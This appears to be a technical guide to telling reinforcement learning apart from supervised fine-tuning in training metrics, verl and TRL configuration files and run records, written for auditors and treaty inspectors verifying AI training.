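# Recognising reinforcement learning in training metrics and configuration files

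## How a training run works and what it records

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the model according to the scores. Developers also train models to imitate existing text. In both cases, software logs numbers at every step of the run and saves the settings the developer chose. An auditor, treaty inspector or outside researcher can often tell from these records which kind of training took place. The records can also show whether the model was scored after a single answer or after many turns of running commands and reading the results.

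### What a training step does

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed calculation that uses them to turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training changes only the weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay on AI policy, gives the example of a network that labels images, whose weights are adjusted so that it gives the correct label a higher probability next time. In each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that is lower when the model does better. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small distance that way. A setting called the learning rate scales the distance.

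Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL all use this machinery. In pretraining the input is a vast stock of existing text, and the loss measures how improbable the model found each token that in fact came next. SFT performs the same calculation on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions paired with the answers the developer would like, and usually counts only the tokens of the answer. The loss for one example answer is

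−Σ log p(token)

where the sum runs over the answer's tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each. In RL the developer supplies questions and a way of scoring, but no answer to copy. The model writes the answer itself, and in the simplest form of RL the loss for that answer is

−A × Σ log p(token)

where A is the advantage: how much better the answer scored than some baseline, often the average for the same question. When A is positive, the update makes the answer more likely, just as SFT would. When A is negative, the update makes it less likely, and plain SFT has no equivalent of that. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, draws the same contrast. SFT teaches specific text token by token, while RL works on whole responses and also gives the model negative examples. Because the two formulas are so close, a column headed "loss"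 in a log settles nothing.

Most RL software penalises the model for moving away from an earlier model. Lambert gives the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The reference policy is a frozen copy of an earlier model, and KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

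A finished model has usually been through several runs of different kinds. For Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, Lambert lists SFT on about a million examples, then preference tuning on about a million pairs of a better and a worse answer, then RL on about ten thousand prompts. For R1, DeepSeek alternated between SFT and RL. It began with SFT on more than 100,000 samples of reasoning, ran RL at large scale, used the resulting model to produce most of a new SFT set of about 800,000 samples, and finished with more RL. Whether training was RL therefore has to be judged for each run rather than for the model as a whole, and an SFT run may well use text that an RL-trained model wrote.

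### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL step begins with a batch of prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for the sum of the first twenty odd numbers. Rollout workers, which are processes that run the current policy, generate four answers, with enough randomness that the answers differ. This generation is called the rollout. A scoring program extracts the final number from each answer and compares it with 400. If one answer is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives the right answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, compares answers to the same prompt in roughly this way. The trainer then updates the weights using all the answers in the batch. Finally, it sends the new weights to the rollout workers, which hold their own copy of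 the model, and the next step starts from the changed policy. Pretraining and SFT on a fixed dataset don't need this transfer because their text does not depend on the current weights.

The scorer can be a learned judge, which is a model that predicts what people would prefer, or a check such as a unit test or an exact match. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of RL runs, distinguishes between training against each. The rest of the step is the same with either.

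The maths question is an example of single-turn training, in which the model answers once and the scorer marks the answer. In agentic training, the model can act several times before it is scored. For example, the prompt might be a bug report with a copy of the faulty code. The model writes a command to search the files, and an environment server, a program that runs the task, executes the command in a terminal and returns the output. The model reads the output, opens a file, makes an edit, runs the tests and edits again when one fails. Each stretch of the model's writing between two inputs from outside is a turn, and the whole sequence, including the terminal's output, is a trajectory. When the model stops or reaches a limit on turns, the server runs a final set of tests, and the reward is 1 if they pass. The comparison with other attempts at the same bug and the transfer of weights work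 as before. During the update, the software normally leaves the terminal's output out of the loss, so that the model learns from its own commands rather than learning to imitate a terminal.

Lambert's general formula for the probability of a trajectory makes the difference exact:

p(trajectory) = ρ(s₀) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here ρ(s₀) is the probability of drawing the starting prompt, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy writes aₜ given sₜ, and the last factor is the probability that the environment then returns sₜ₊₁. The product runs over the turns. The maths question has one turn and the environment returns nothing, so only ρ(s₀) and one factor of π remain, however long the model reasons before answering. In the bug fix, the terminal supplies a new sₜ₊₁ after every command. Training has to run that terminal thousands of times, and the infrastructure for doing so leaves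 its own traces.

### The files a run leaves

Tinker, a training service from the company Thinking Machines, offers a concrete case. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* lists what an RL run writes to its log directory:

| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `metrics.jsonl` | One line per training iteration with all the scalar metrics, single numbers such as mean reward |
| `config.json` | The settings: model, dataset, learning rate and so on |
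| `checkpoints.jsonl` | One line per saved copy of the model, with its location and the state of the run at that point |
| `train_iteration_…_rollout_summaries.jsonl` | Trajectory records: one line per trajectory, with its steps, lengths and rewards |
| `train_iteration_…_logtree.json` and a readable `.html` version | Transcripts: prompts, responses and details of the grading |
| `eval_…` | The same kinds of record for evaluations |
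| `code.diff` | Edits to the code that the developer had not yet committed when the run started |

Common entries in the metrics file include `env/all/reward/total` (the mean total reward), `ac_tokens_per_turn` (how much the model wrote per turn), `entropy` (how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are), two estimates of KL divergence, the learning rate and a set of timings. An SFT log would also include the learning rate and some of the timings, but ordinarily no reward.

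The trajectory records are more informative. Each has a total reward and a list of steps, and each step gives the lengths of the model's input and output, any reward at that point and whether the episode ended there. A "step" in this file is a turn within one trajectory, not a training step. The maths question would have one step, and the bug fix would have one for every turn. To read the text itself, the examiner needs the transcripts, which by default cover only four groups of trajectories per iteration.

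Evaluation records also contain trajectories and scores, but an evaluation tests the model without changing its weights. A developer can run one during SFT, so trajectories in a directory are evidence of RL only if they were used to update the weights. The code difference may matter more than the configuration, because a developer could rewrite the scoring function just before the run without changing any settings.

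### Why an outsider would ask

Much of the interest in how a model learned comes from people who worry about agents, AI systems that pursue goals by acting. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the danger of escaping human control. They propose an alternative without goals, called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and estimate how probable an answer is. They also argue that a model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, and that developers typically make it so afterwards through instruction tuning and RL from human feedback. If they are right, the record of post-training is a good place to look for that change.

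RL and agency are less closely linked than this suggests. Instruction tuning is a form of SFT, so on the same account a run without RL can also give a model goals. Bengio and colleagues see danger in imitation as well, because the people who wrote the training text had goals. They also point out that the right prompts and surrounding software can turn even an untuned model into an agent. An examiner could also mistake a non-agentic system for an agent. Scientist AI is designed to be non-agentic, but it might build on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects in proportion to a reward, so its training logs could contain both a policy and a reward.

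Aguirre would regulate AI systems according to what they can do. Developers would face strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, while weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for lighter treatment. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful but controllable "Tool AI" instead. The essay also proposes a hard cap on computation and, among its hardware measures, "attested training", which is cryptographic proof that particular code, data and computing power produced a model. A developer seeking lighter treatment for a passive system would presumably have to show that it was passive, and a record of whether the model had practised acting over many turns would be relevant evidence.

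*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a treaty under which inspectors would read training code. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long halt to the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications). For runs between 10²² FLOP (about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips) and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit all training code and data beforehand. Inspectors from the United States and China would then check on site that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either side could refuse. The draft's definition of a training run mentions RL, but a technical body would decide what goes on the list, so it is unclear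 whether RL on long agent tasks would be allowed.

Post-training has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the general limit. It covers any run after a model's pretraining, and any further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose this limit because between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train by mid-2025, and many of them were free to download. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they could stop large modifications. The draft counts RL as pretraining if it comes before any adaptation to particular tasks, so an inspector who had established that a run was RL would still need to know which checkpoint it started from before choosing the limit.

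Article IV of the treaty text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, has the same numbers and also requires the code. It has no approved list, however, and the inspecting agency would be taken to consent if it neither replied nor asked for more time within thirty days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Five include some way of auditing declared training runs, by cryptographic proof or by rerunning the declared work, and four require approval before training starts. Much of this literature focuses on the size of a run and gives little detail about the kind of training involved. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the scale of pretraining as their main test case, and add that later agreements might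 have to cover post-training or the use of finished models.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that issues signed receipts for the chip's work. They write that an analyst could in principle tell from the receipts whether a model had gone through RL, but that this fact alone "may not be very useful". They hope later research will tie safety properties to particular training methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still includes training techniques among the things such a processor could verify.

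An outsider seems to learn little from knowing only that a model was trained with RL. Lambert names Claude, Llama 3, Nemotron and Tülu 3 among the models whose makers used RL from human feedback, so the description would fit most of the well-known assistants. It would fit a model trained briefly on ten thousand maths prompts as well as one trained for months to operate a computer. An outsider learns more from how much RL there was, on what tasks, and whether the model acted or only answered, and finding that out requires the detailed records.

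### Where the evidence comes from

The leading laboratories do not publish the internal logs of their RL runs. Lambert says the most complex models "have not released full details of their training process". Outsiders can study the runs that researchers choose to publish, and open training software, whose source code shows what it records and under which names. Many of the published runs are small. Verma used one or a few GPUs at a time, while published frontier research on RL with checkable rewards might use dozens for two weeks. Published runs are also a biased sample, because researchers mostly publish what worked. Verma's book is an exception, organised around failures such as a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A laboratory's private software may well use different names and file layouts, so a match with open RL software is stronger evidence for RL than a mismatch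 is against it.

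## Reading the configuration file

An examiner can start with the settings, which are far shorter than the logs and show what the developer configured the software to do. verl, an open-source library for RL on language models, keeps its settings in nested YAML files, a plain-text format that pairs each setting's name, or key, with a value. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language reference updated in July 2026, lists a few hundred keys with their defaults. A dotted name shows where a key sits in the nesting. For example, `actor_rollout_ref.rollout.n` is the setting `n` in the `rollout` part of the `actor_rollout_ref` section, which also covers the actor (verl's word for the policy) and the reference model.

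In TRL, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, the developer writes the settings in a Python script rather than a central settings file. The script passes some settings to an object named `GRPOConfig` and others directly to the trainer, as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* shows.

### Keys by the job they do

In this table, verl keys that begin with `actor` or `rollout` sit inside `actor_rollout_ref`.

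| Job | verl key and default | TRL setting and default |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage estimator | `algorithm.adv_estimator`: gae | Follows from the choice of GRPO trainer |
| Answers per prompt | `rollout.n`: 1 | `num_generations`: 8 |
| Sampling temperature | `rollout.temperature`: 1.0 | `temperature`: 1.0 |
| Clipping range | `actor.clip_ratio`: 0.2 | `epsilon`: 0.2 |
| Reward function | `reward.custom_reward_function.path`: null | `reward_funcs`, in the script |
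| Reward model | `reward.reward_model.enable`: false | `reward_funcs`, in the script |
| Reference model | `actor.use_kl_loss`: false; `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward`: false | `beta`: 0.0 |
| Rollout engine | `rollout.name`: no default | `use_vllm`: false |
| Turns and tools | `rollout.multi_turn.enable`: false; `rollout.agent.default_agent_loop`: single_turn_agent | `tools`, `environment_factory` and `rollout_func`, in the script |

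The advantage estimator is probably the most informative line, because SFT doesn't use one. verl's default, `gae`, stands for Generalized Advantage Estimation. It is used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL method OpenAI proposed in 2017, and it needs a critic, a second model that learns to predict future reward and whose predictions serve as the baseline. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* lists `grpo` and `rloo` among the alternatives, and these don't need a critic.

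The number of answers per prompt, `rollout.n`, depends on the estimator. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so users should raise `rollout.n` above 1, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. The number of trajectories per step is `rollout.n` times `data.train_batch_size`, the number of prompts per step. With eight answers per prompt, the default batch of 1,024 prompts would produce 8,192 trajectories.

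Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero the model always picks its most probable token, so all the answers in a group would normally be identical, earn the same reward and have an advantage of zero. verl keeps its sampling settings for evaluation in a separate section, `val_kwargs`, where the default temperature is zero. An examiner who finds `temperature: 0` should check which section it came from.

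The clipping range limits how far one batch can push the policy. For each token, let r be the probability under the policy now divided by the probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO and GRPO then maximise

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and ε is the clipping range. With ε at 0.2, the model gains nothing more from a good answer's token once r passes 1.2, or from a bad answer's token once r drops below 0.8. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, which is TRL's default, the formula reduces to the unclipped one. A clipping range in the settings therefore doesn't show that clipping ever happened.

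The rollout engine is the program that generates the answers, usually vLLM or SGLang, both built for fast generation. verl requires the user to choose one. TRL by default generates with the model's ordinary `generate()` method, so the configuration file for a TRL run can set up RL without naming an engine.

RL needs prompts, a way to generate answers from the current policy, a source of reward, a rule that turns rewards into updates, and an optimiser to apply them. A run can leave out the critic, the reference model, the learned reward model, clipping, and any settings for turns and tools. The KL penalty, which uses the reference model, is also optional, although many descriptions of RL treat it as essential. verl's *Config Explanation* states that the software enables the reference model only when at least one of the two KL switches is true, and both are false by default. With `beta: 0.0`,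 TRL's trainer never loads one. Hugging Face explains that several studies found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO and that leaving it out has become common practice.

### Supervised fine-tuning and evaluation settings

verl's documentation of its SFT file, `sft_trainer.yaml`, covers an optimiser and a model to start from. It has no rollout engine, sampling temperature, advantage estimator or reward. What an SFT run does need is a dataset containing the answers to copy.

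RL datasets, like supervised ones, can contain answers. One of Hugging Face's sample reward functions extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a `ground_truth` column in the dataset, which only the scoring function reads. A column of answers is therefore compatible with either kind of training.

The files also share some vocabulary. The SFT file contains `clip_grad: 1.0`, which caps the size of the gradient in each weight update and is unrelated to the clipping range in PPO. Both files contain a learning rate, which verl sets by default to 0.00001 for SFT and a tenth of that, 0.000001, for the policy in RL. TRL likewise lowers its general default of 0.00005 to 0.000001 for GRPO. A very low learning rate is only a weak hint of RL because developers often change this setting.

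Evaluation settings can look like RL settings. verl's `evaluation.yaml` has a section for a custom reward function and a key named `reward_model_key`, which, despite its name, holds the name of the column of reference answers. The configuration has no optimiser, and the evaluation scores answers that already exist in a file. The RL trainer can also run as an evaluation. If `trainer.val_only` is true, it validates the model without training it, even though the configuration contains every RL key.

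### Keys that are present but switched off

verl's resolved configuration, the full settings with defaults filled in, contains keys for features that the run does not use. A run that trains a model to answer maths questions once, with no KL penalty, would by default still have these lines:

- `kl_loss_coef: 0.001` and `target_kl: 0.1`, although both KL switches are false
- `max_tool_response_length: 256`, although the run has no tools
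- `agent.num_workers: 8` and `default_agent_loop: single_turn_agent`, although the model answers only once
- `critic.model.path: ~/models/deepseek-llm-7b-chat`, even if the estimator is `grpo` and there is no critic

A search for "kl", "tool", "agent" or "critic" would find all four, but a match doesn't show that the run uses the feature. The sample file in *Config Explanation* includes the path of a reward model, `~/models/Anomy-RM-v0.1`, but the path has no effect because it is under `enable: False`. The prefix `ppo_` is also weak evidence of PPO, because verl uses keys such as `ppo_mini_batch_size` for its other RL algorithms as well. The experiment name may not describe the run either, because it defaults to `gsm8k`, the name of a set of school maths problems, unless the developer changes it.

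Before interpreting a group of keys, the examiner has to find the switch that governs it and read its value. A coefficient of 0.001 has no effect when its switch is false, even if it looks like a deliberate choice.

The value `null` is harder to interpret because its meaning varies from key to key. For `tool_config_path`, it means this key supplies no tools. For `critic.enable`, it means the software chooses the setting automatically. For the reward function's path, it means verl uses one of its built-in reward functions, so the run still has a reward. In TRL, the equivalent value for `max_tool_calling_iterations` means an agent may call tools without limit.

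Defaults also change between versions. verl's *Agentic RL Training*, last updated in July 2025, says that developers must set `data.return_raw_chat=True` and `rollout.mode=async` to use an agent loop, the code that alternates between the model and its tools. Both settings in a launch command from that period are modest evidence of agentic training. A year later they were the defaults in verl's Chinese reference, so their presence in a resolved configuration from mid-2026 is not evidence of agentic training. The way a setting is written can vary too. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* has one sample with `multi_turn: True` and another with `multi_turn` as a section containing `enable: True`. The examiner therefore needs the defaults for the version that the developer installed, which may not match the current documentation.

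### Opening the files behind the keys

Some of the most important values in a configuration file are paths, such as the path to the Python file that defines the reward function. Only that Python file shows what the model was rewarded for. The simplest example for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, gives longer answers a higher reward, whatever they contain. TRL also passes the trainer's current state to the reward function, so a developer can write one that changes during training while every setting stays the same.

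The sample tools in verl's multi-turn guide are a weather lookup and a calculator. A developer enables them with `multi_turn.enable: True`, `default_agent_loop: tool_agent` and a path to the tool file. The same settings could give a model a terminal, so anyone trying to judge what the model practised has to open the tool file.

Multi-turn training doesn't always involve tools. In verl's *Interaction System for Multi-turn RL Training*, a program replies to the model's answer and may let it try again, for up to ten turns in the sample settings. Those settings have an `interaction_config_path` and no tool list. The key is the same whether the program only prompts the model to reconsider a sum or provides an environment in which the model acts, so telling them apart again requires reading the file it points to.

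An examiner can also make the opposite mistake and miss agentic training, because verl can choose the agent loop separately for each row of the dataset. If a row has an `agent_name` field, its value selects either the tool-using loop or the single-turn one. `default_agent_loop` applies only to rows without that field. According to verl's multi-turn guide, a run may use the tool-using loop whenever it has tools configured or `multi_turn.enable` is true. A run can therefore be agentic even if its resolved configuration has `single_turn_agent` as the default, so the examiner has to look at the columns of the data files.

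Those columns can indicate what kind of task the model is being trained on. Uni-Agent's *Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes training software, built on verl, whose data rows contain a prompt, an `agent_name` and a `tools_kwargs` field. That field holds the image for the task's sandbox (an isolated computing environment), a command for resetting the code repository, and information for the reward. A dataset for single-turn maths would be unlikely to include a repository reset command. The software documented in PSRL's *Agentic RL* has similar keys but specifies the environment in the settings instead, with values such as `mini_swe_env`.

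TRL's `GRPOConfig` leaves out more, because developers pass the reward functions, tools and environment directly to the trainer. A developer could use identical `GRPOConfig` values to train one model to answer maths questions and another to operate a simulated environment, so the examiner needs the script to identify the task.

The file also gives the starting model as a path, `actor_rollout_ref.model.path`, which an inspector under the draft treaty would need. But by default, verl resumes from the latest checkpoint in the run's output directory if it finds one, so the weights at the first logged step may come from an earlier run that used the same directory.

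### Launch command, resolved configuration and code difference

Three records describe the settings of a run, and each has gaps.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Launch command | The settings the developer typed for this run | Defaults, settings inside scripts, the contents of files |
| Resolved configuration | The value of every key in the settings file | Which values the developer chose, arguments passed in code, the contents of files |
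| Code difference | Edits the developer had not committed when the run started | Committed edits, files that Git does not track, installed libraries, data |

The launch command is the best record of what the person running the training intended. AgentFly's *Training Config Reference (Hydra)*, which covers another agent library that trains through verl, explains that every `key=value` pair in a training script overrides one entry in verl's larger settings tree. If `multi_turn.enable=True` is among the overrides, someone set it explicitly. If the command doesn't mention KL, the examiner has to look up the default.

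AgentFly and verl both manage their settings with Hydra, an open-source configuration tool. Hydra's *working directory* page shows that the tool saves two useful files for each run: `overrides.yaml`, which contains the command-line overrides, and `config.yaml`, which contains the configuration. An examiner can compare the two to separate the developer's choices from the defaults. Some values in a saved configuration may be references to other keys, such as `${data.max_response_length}`. Hydra's `--cfg` option prints the configuration instead of starting the run, and adding `--resolve` replaces the references with their values. An examiner who has the command and the version of the code that the developer used can therefore rebuild the resolved configuration without training anything.

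Even a resolved configuration can differ from the settings the software used. verl calculates the total number of training steps after the run has started, so a saved file may contain only the placeholder −1. Code can also change other values during the run, and the examiner would have to read the code to notice.

The code difference is useful only with the commit it applies to. The Weights & Biases experiment tracker, which many developers use, records the repository's address and latest commit only if the developer starts the run inside a Git repository. Weights & Biases' *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* adds that the commit and the launch command are hidden from external users, even in public projects. An outside researcher who browses a public run will therefore see its curves and perhaps its settings, but will have to ask the developer for the commit and launch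 command.

The tracker's settings page may be incomplete too. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, part of a Harvard engineering handbook, advises users to pass every value that affects the result to the tracker themselves, including the dataset version. A reward key could be missing from that page only because the developer never passed it to the tracker.

Disagreement between the records is worth investigating. If the command contains `multi_turn.enable=True` but the resolved configuration has `false`, either the two files come from different runs or some code changed the value in between.

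### A worked extract

Suppose an examiner receives a resolved verl configuration with these lines. The run is invented, but the keys are real.

```
 1  data.train_files: /data/train_v3.parquet
 2  data.train_batch_size: 128
 3  actor_rollout_ref.actor.use_kl_loss: false
 4  actor_rollout_ref.actor.kl_loss_coef: 0.001
 5  actor_rollout_ref.rollout.name: vllm
 6  actor_rollout_ref.rollout.n: 8
 7  actor_rollout_ref.rollout.temperature: 1.0
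 8  actor_rollout_ref.rollout.multi_turn.enable: false
 9  actor_rollout_ref.rollout.multi_turn.tool_config_path: /code/tools.yaml
10  actor_rollout_ref.rollout.agent.default_agent_loop: single_turn_agent
11  algorithm.adv_estimator: grpo
12  algorithm.use_kl_in_reward: false
13  reward.custom_reward_function.path: /code/score.py
14  trainer.val_only: false
```

Line 1 gives the data's location but not its content, so the examiner notes that the data file needs to be opened. Line 2 sets 128 prompts per step and line 6 sets eight answers per prompt, which makes 1,024 trajectories per step.

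The KL coefficient in line 4 has no effect because the switch in line 3 is false, so the coefficient alone doesn't show that the run uses a KL penalty. Line 12 turns off the other KL switch, so the run has no reference model. This is normal for recent GRPO runs and isn't evidence against RL.

Lines 5 to 7 set vLLM to generate eight answers to each prompt, at a temperature that makes them differ. A developer generating text for a later SFT run could use the same lines. Line 11 rules out that reading because it sets an advantage estimator, which the software needs only if it will use the rewards in an update. Line 13 supplies the scoring program, and line 14 confirms that the run was meant to train the model, not just validate it.

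Of the remaining lines, 8 and 10 suggest single-turn training. But line 9 has a path where the default is `null`, so somebody supplied a list of tools. With tools configured, verl can send individual rows of the dataset to the tool-using loop, whatever default line 10 sets.

Suppose the examiner opens the three files and finds that `score.py` runs a set of unit tests and returns 1 if they all pass, `tools.yaml` defines a tool that executes shell commands, and the dataset has an `agent_name` column with `tool_agent` in 9,000 of its 10,000 rows. The examiner can provisionally conclude that the developer configured GRPO without a KL penalty, mostly on coding tasks in which the model could run commands before the tests scored its work. If the column were missing, the same fourteen lines would suggest single-turn training with an unused tool list. In either case, the examiner still has to check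 the conclusion against the run's logs, because the files only show what the developer set up.

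## Reward and advantage curves

A reward curve shows the mean reward, which is the average score of the attempts in each step. On its own it is weak evidence of RL, because evaluations and some preference-tuning methods also log rewards. Advantages, which the training software computes from the rewards by comparing each attempt with a baseline, are better evidence because they have little use except in updating the weights.

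### From rewards to advantages

GRPO standardises the rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers and three are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong answer has −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. The three positive advantages and the five negative ones sum to zero.

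*Too Correct to Learn* (2026), a paper on training with easy problems, points out that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The update therefore makes a faulty step more likely if the answer containing it still reaches the right result.

An examiner who recalculates advantages from the trajectory records may get slightly different numbers. The calculation above uses the population standard deviation, which divides by n, but verl uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. For the same group, this gives a standard deviation of 0.518 and advantages of +1.21 and −0.72. If the developer sets `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false, verl does not divide by the standard deviation, and the advantages are +0.625 and −0.375.

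The sample version also caps every advantage in a group of n answers at (n − 1)/√n, whatever the rewards are. The cap is 2.47 for eight answers and 3.75 for sixteen, and a group reaches it when one answer is right and the rest are wrong. A log in which the largest advantage stays at 2.47 step after step fits a configuration with `rollout.n: 8`. A value above the cap suggests that the configuration belongs to a different run, or that the developer changed how the software calculates advantages.

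### What PPO logs in addition

PPO takes its baseline from the critic's predictions, so it can give each token its own advantage. The software works backwards from the end of the answer:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Here Vₜ is the critic's prediction at token t of the reward still to come, γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the rewards that followed rather than on the critic. In NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, rₜ is a KL penalty at each token, with the environment's score added at the last token.

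verl sets both γ and λ to 1 by default. The intermediate predictions then cancel, and without a KL penalty Aₜ is simply the final reward minus Vₜ. Suppose an answer turns out to be correct, and the critic predicted 0.3 at the start and 0.9 after the decisive step. The first token has an advantage of 0.7 and a token after the decisive step has only 0.1, because by then success was no surprise. GRPO would have given both tokens the same value.

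verl then "whitens" these advantages. nano-verl's *Source code for verl.utils.torch_functional* shows the operation, which subtracts the mean over all response tokens and divides by the standard deviation. The mean advantage in a PPO log is therefore close to zero by construction.

A run with a critic also logs the critic's performance. verl records its loss (`critic/vf_loss`), how often clipping limited its updates (`critic/vf_clipfrac`), its average prediction (`critic/vpred_mean`) and its explained variance (`critic/vf_explained_var`). Explained variance is 1 − Var(returns − values)/Var(returns), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic no better than a constant guess. RLinf is software for training robots, among other things, and its *Training Metrics* lists near-equivalents named `value_loss`, `value_clip_ratio` and `explained_variance`.

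GRPO runs have no critic, but verl still logs `critic/rewards/mean` and `critic/advantages/mean` for them, so the `critic/` prefix alone doesn't show that a run had a critic. The value metrics are better evidence.

### Averaging over answers or over tokens

The eight advantages in the worked group average zero, but the log may show something else. Suppose each correct answer has 200 tokens and each wrong one has 400. The group then has 600 tokens with an advantage of +1.291 and 2,000 tokens with −0.775, and the mean over tokens is

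(600 × 1.291 − 2,000 × 0.775) / 2,600 ≈ −0.30

verl logs this token-weighted mean for advantages, but its mean reward is over whole sequences. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils*, which adapts verl's code, shows both calculations. It adds up the rewards within each sequence and averages the totals, but for advantages it collects the value at every response token and averages those. With verl's sample standard deviation, the worked group would appear in the log as −0.28.

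GRPO's mean advantage should stay near zero by design, according to the publisher Manning's page for a textbook chapter on the method. This is true of a mean over answers, but verl logs a mean over tokens, so longer answers count for more. A steadily negative mean in a verl log therefore indicates that worse answers tend to be longer than better answers to the same prompt, and isn't a sign of a fault. A positive mean indicates the opposite.

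Long wrong answers are common in GRPO runs. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the original form of GRPO artificially lengthens answers during training, especially incorrect ones. That form divides each answer's loss by its length, so a 400-token wrong answer gets half the penalty per token of a 200-token one.

### Why the loss can stay at zero

An SFT loss is never negative, and it falls as the model fits its example answers better. Someone used to SFT who sees a loss of zero on every line of a GRPO log may conclude that the model learned nothing.

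Without clipping, the GRPO loss for one token is −A × r, where r is the probability ratio that PPO and GRPO clip. At the first update after generation, the current policy is still the one that generated the answers, so every r is 1. Each answer's average loss is therefore −A, and the average over the group is zero.

The gradient depends on how the loss would change if the weights moved. Two one-token answers with advantages of +1 and −1 have an average loss of (−r₁ + r₂)/2, which is zero when both ratios are 1. Raising r₁ or lowering r₂ would make the loss negative, so the optimiser does both. The trainer then generates new answers from the new policy, the ratios return to 1, and the next logged loss is zero again, however much the model improves.

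In May 2025 a TRL user posted a log of this kind in a forum thread titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. The user was training a model to choose settings for database queries, with four answers per prompt. The loss is 0.0 in all 48 lines of the log, but the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) stays between 0.066 and 0.125. The average loss in the final summary is 0.0000217.

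Another forum member explained that the advantages cancel, leaving only the KL penalty. To check this, they multiplied the last logged KL divergence by 0.04, the penalty's default coefficient in TRL at the time, and got 0.0000221. Averaging the KL over all 48 lines before multiplying gives 0.0000217, which is even closer to the reported loss. The KL penalty therefore accounts for essentially all of that loss. The individual lines probably show 0.0 because the software rounds to four decimal places.

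The log is good evidence that the weights changed, but not that the model got better. The mean reward was 1.72 over the first twelve lines and 1.71 over the last twelve.

The cancellation depends on how the software averages. Hugging Face describes several options for TRL, and verl has equivalents. For the worked group, with no KL penalty, they give these losses at the first update:

| Averaging | TRL `loss_type` | verl `loss_agg_mode` | Logged loss |
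|---|---|---|---|
| Within each answer, then over answers | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-mean` | 0 |
| Over all tokens together | `dapo` (default) | `token-mean` (default) | +0.30 |
| Sum over tokens, divided by the number of answers and a fixed length, here 512 | `dr_grpo` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | +0.19 |

The table uses the population standard deviation, and verl's own figures would be about 6% smaller. Both libraries now average over all tokens by default, so a recent run with default settings will usually have a small loss that varies with answer lengths. If all the answers had the same length, every row would be zero.

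A second update on the same answers also moves the loss away from zero, because the policy has changed since it generated them and the ratios are no longer exactly 1. The same happens when later updates in a step use other answers from the same batch. By default, verl splits its 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256 and makes four updates per step, and only the first starts with every ratio at 1.

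Some GRPO code uses the simpler loss −A × Σ log p, which can be large. *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning* shows the first five steps of a small run. The loss is zero for the first two steps, when every reward is zero, then climbs from 0.36 to 3.32 as the mean reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Over the same steps, the average answer grows from 8 tokens to 251, which probably explains most of the increase in loss. In an SFT run, a ninefold rise in the loss would suggest a serious problem.

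von Csefalvay, in *The post-training instrument cluster*, warns that the GRPO loss can also fall because the model is getting worse. If all the answers become similarly mediocre, the advantages shrink and so does the loss. This needs a qualification for the usual form of GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small differences back up. Rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce advantages as large as rewards of 0 and 1 do. The advantages disappear only when the rewards in a group are identical, or so close that the tiny constant in the denominator matters.

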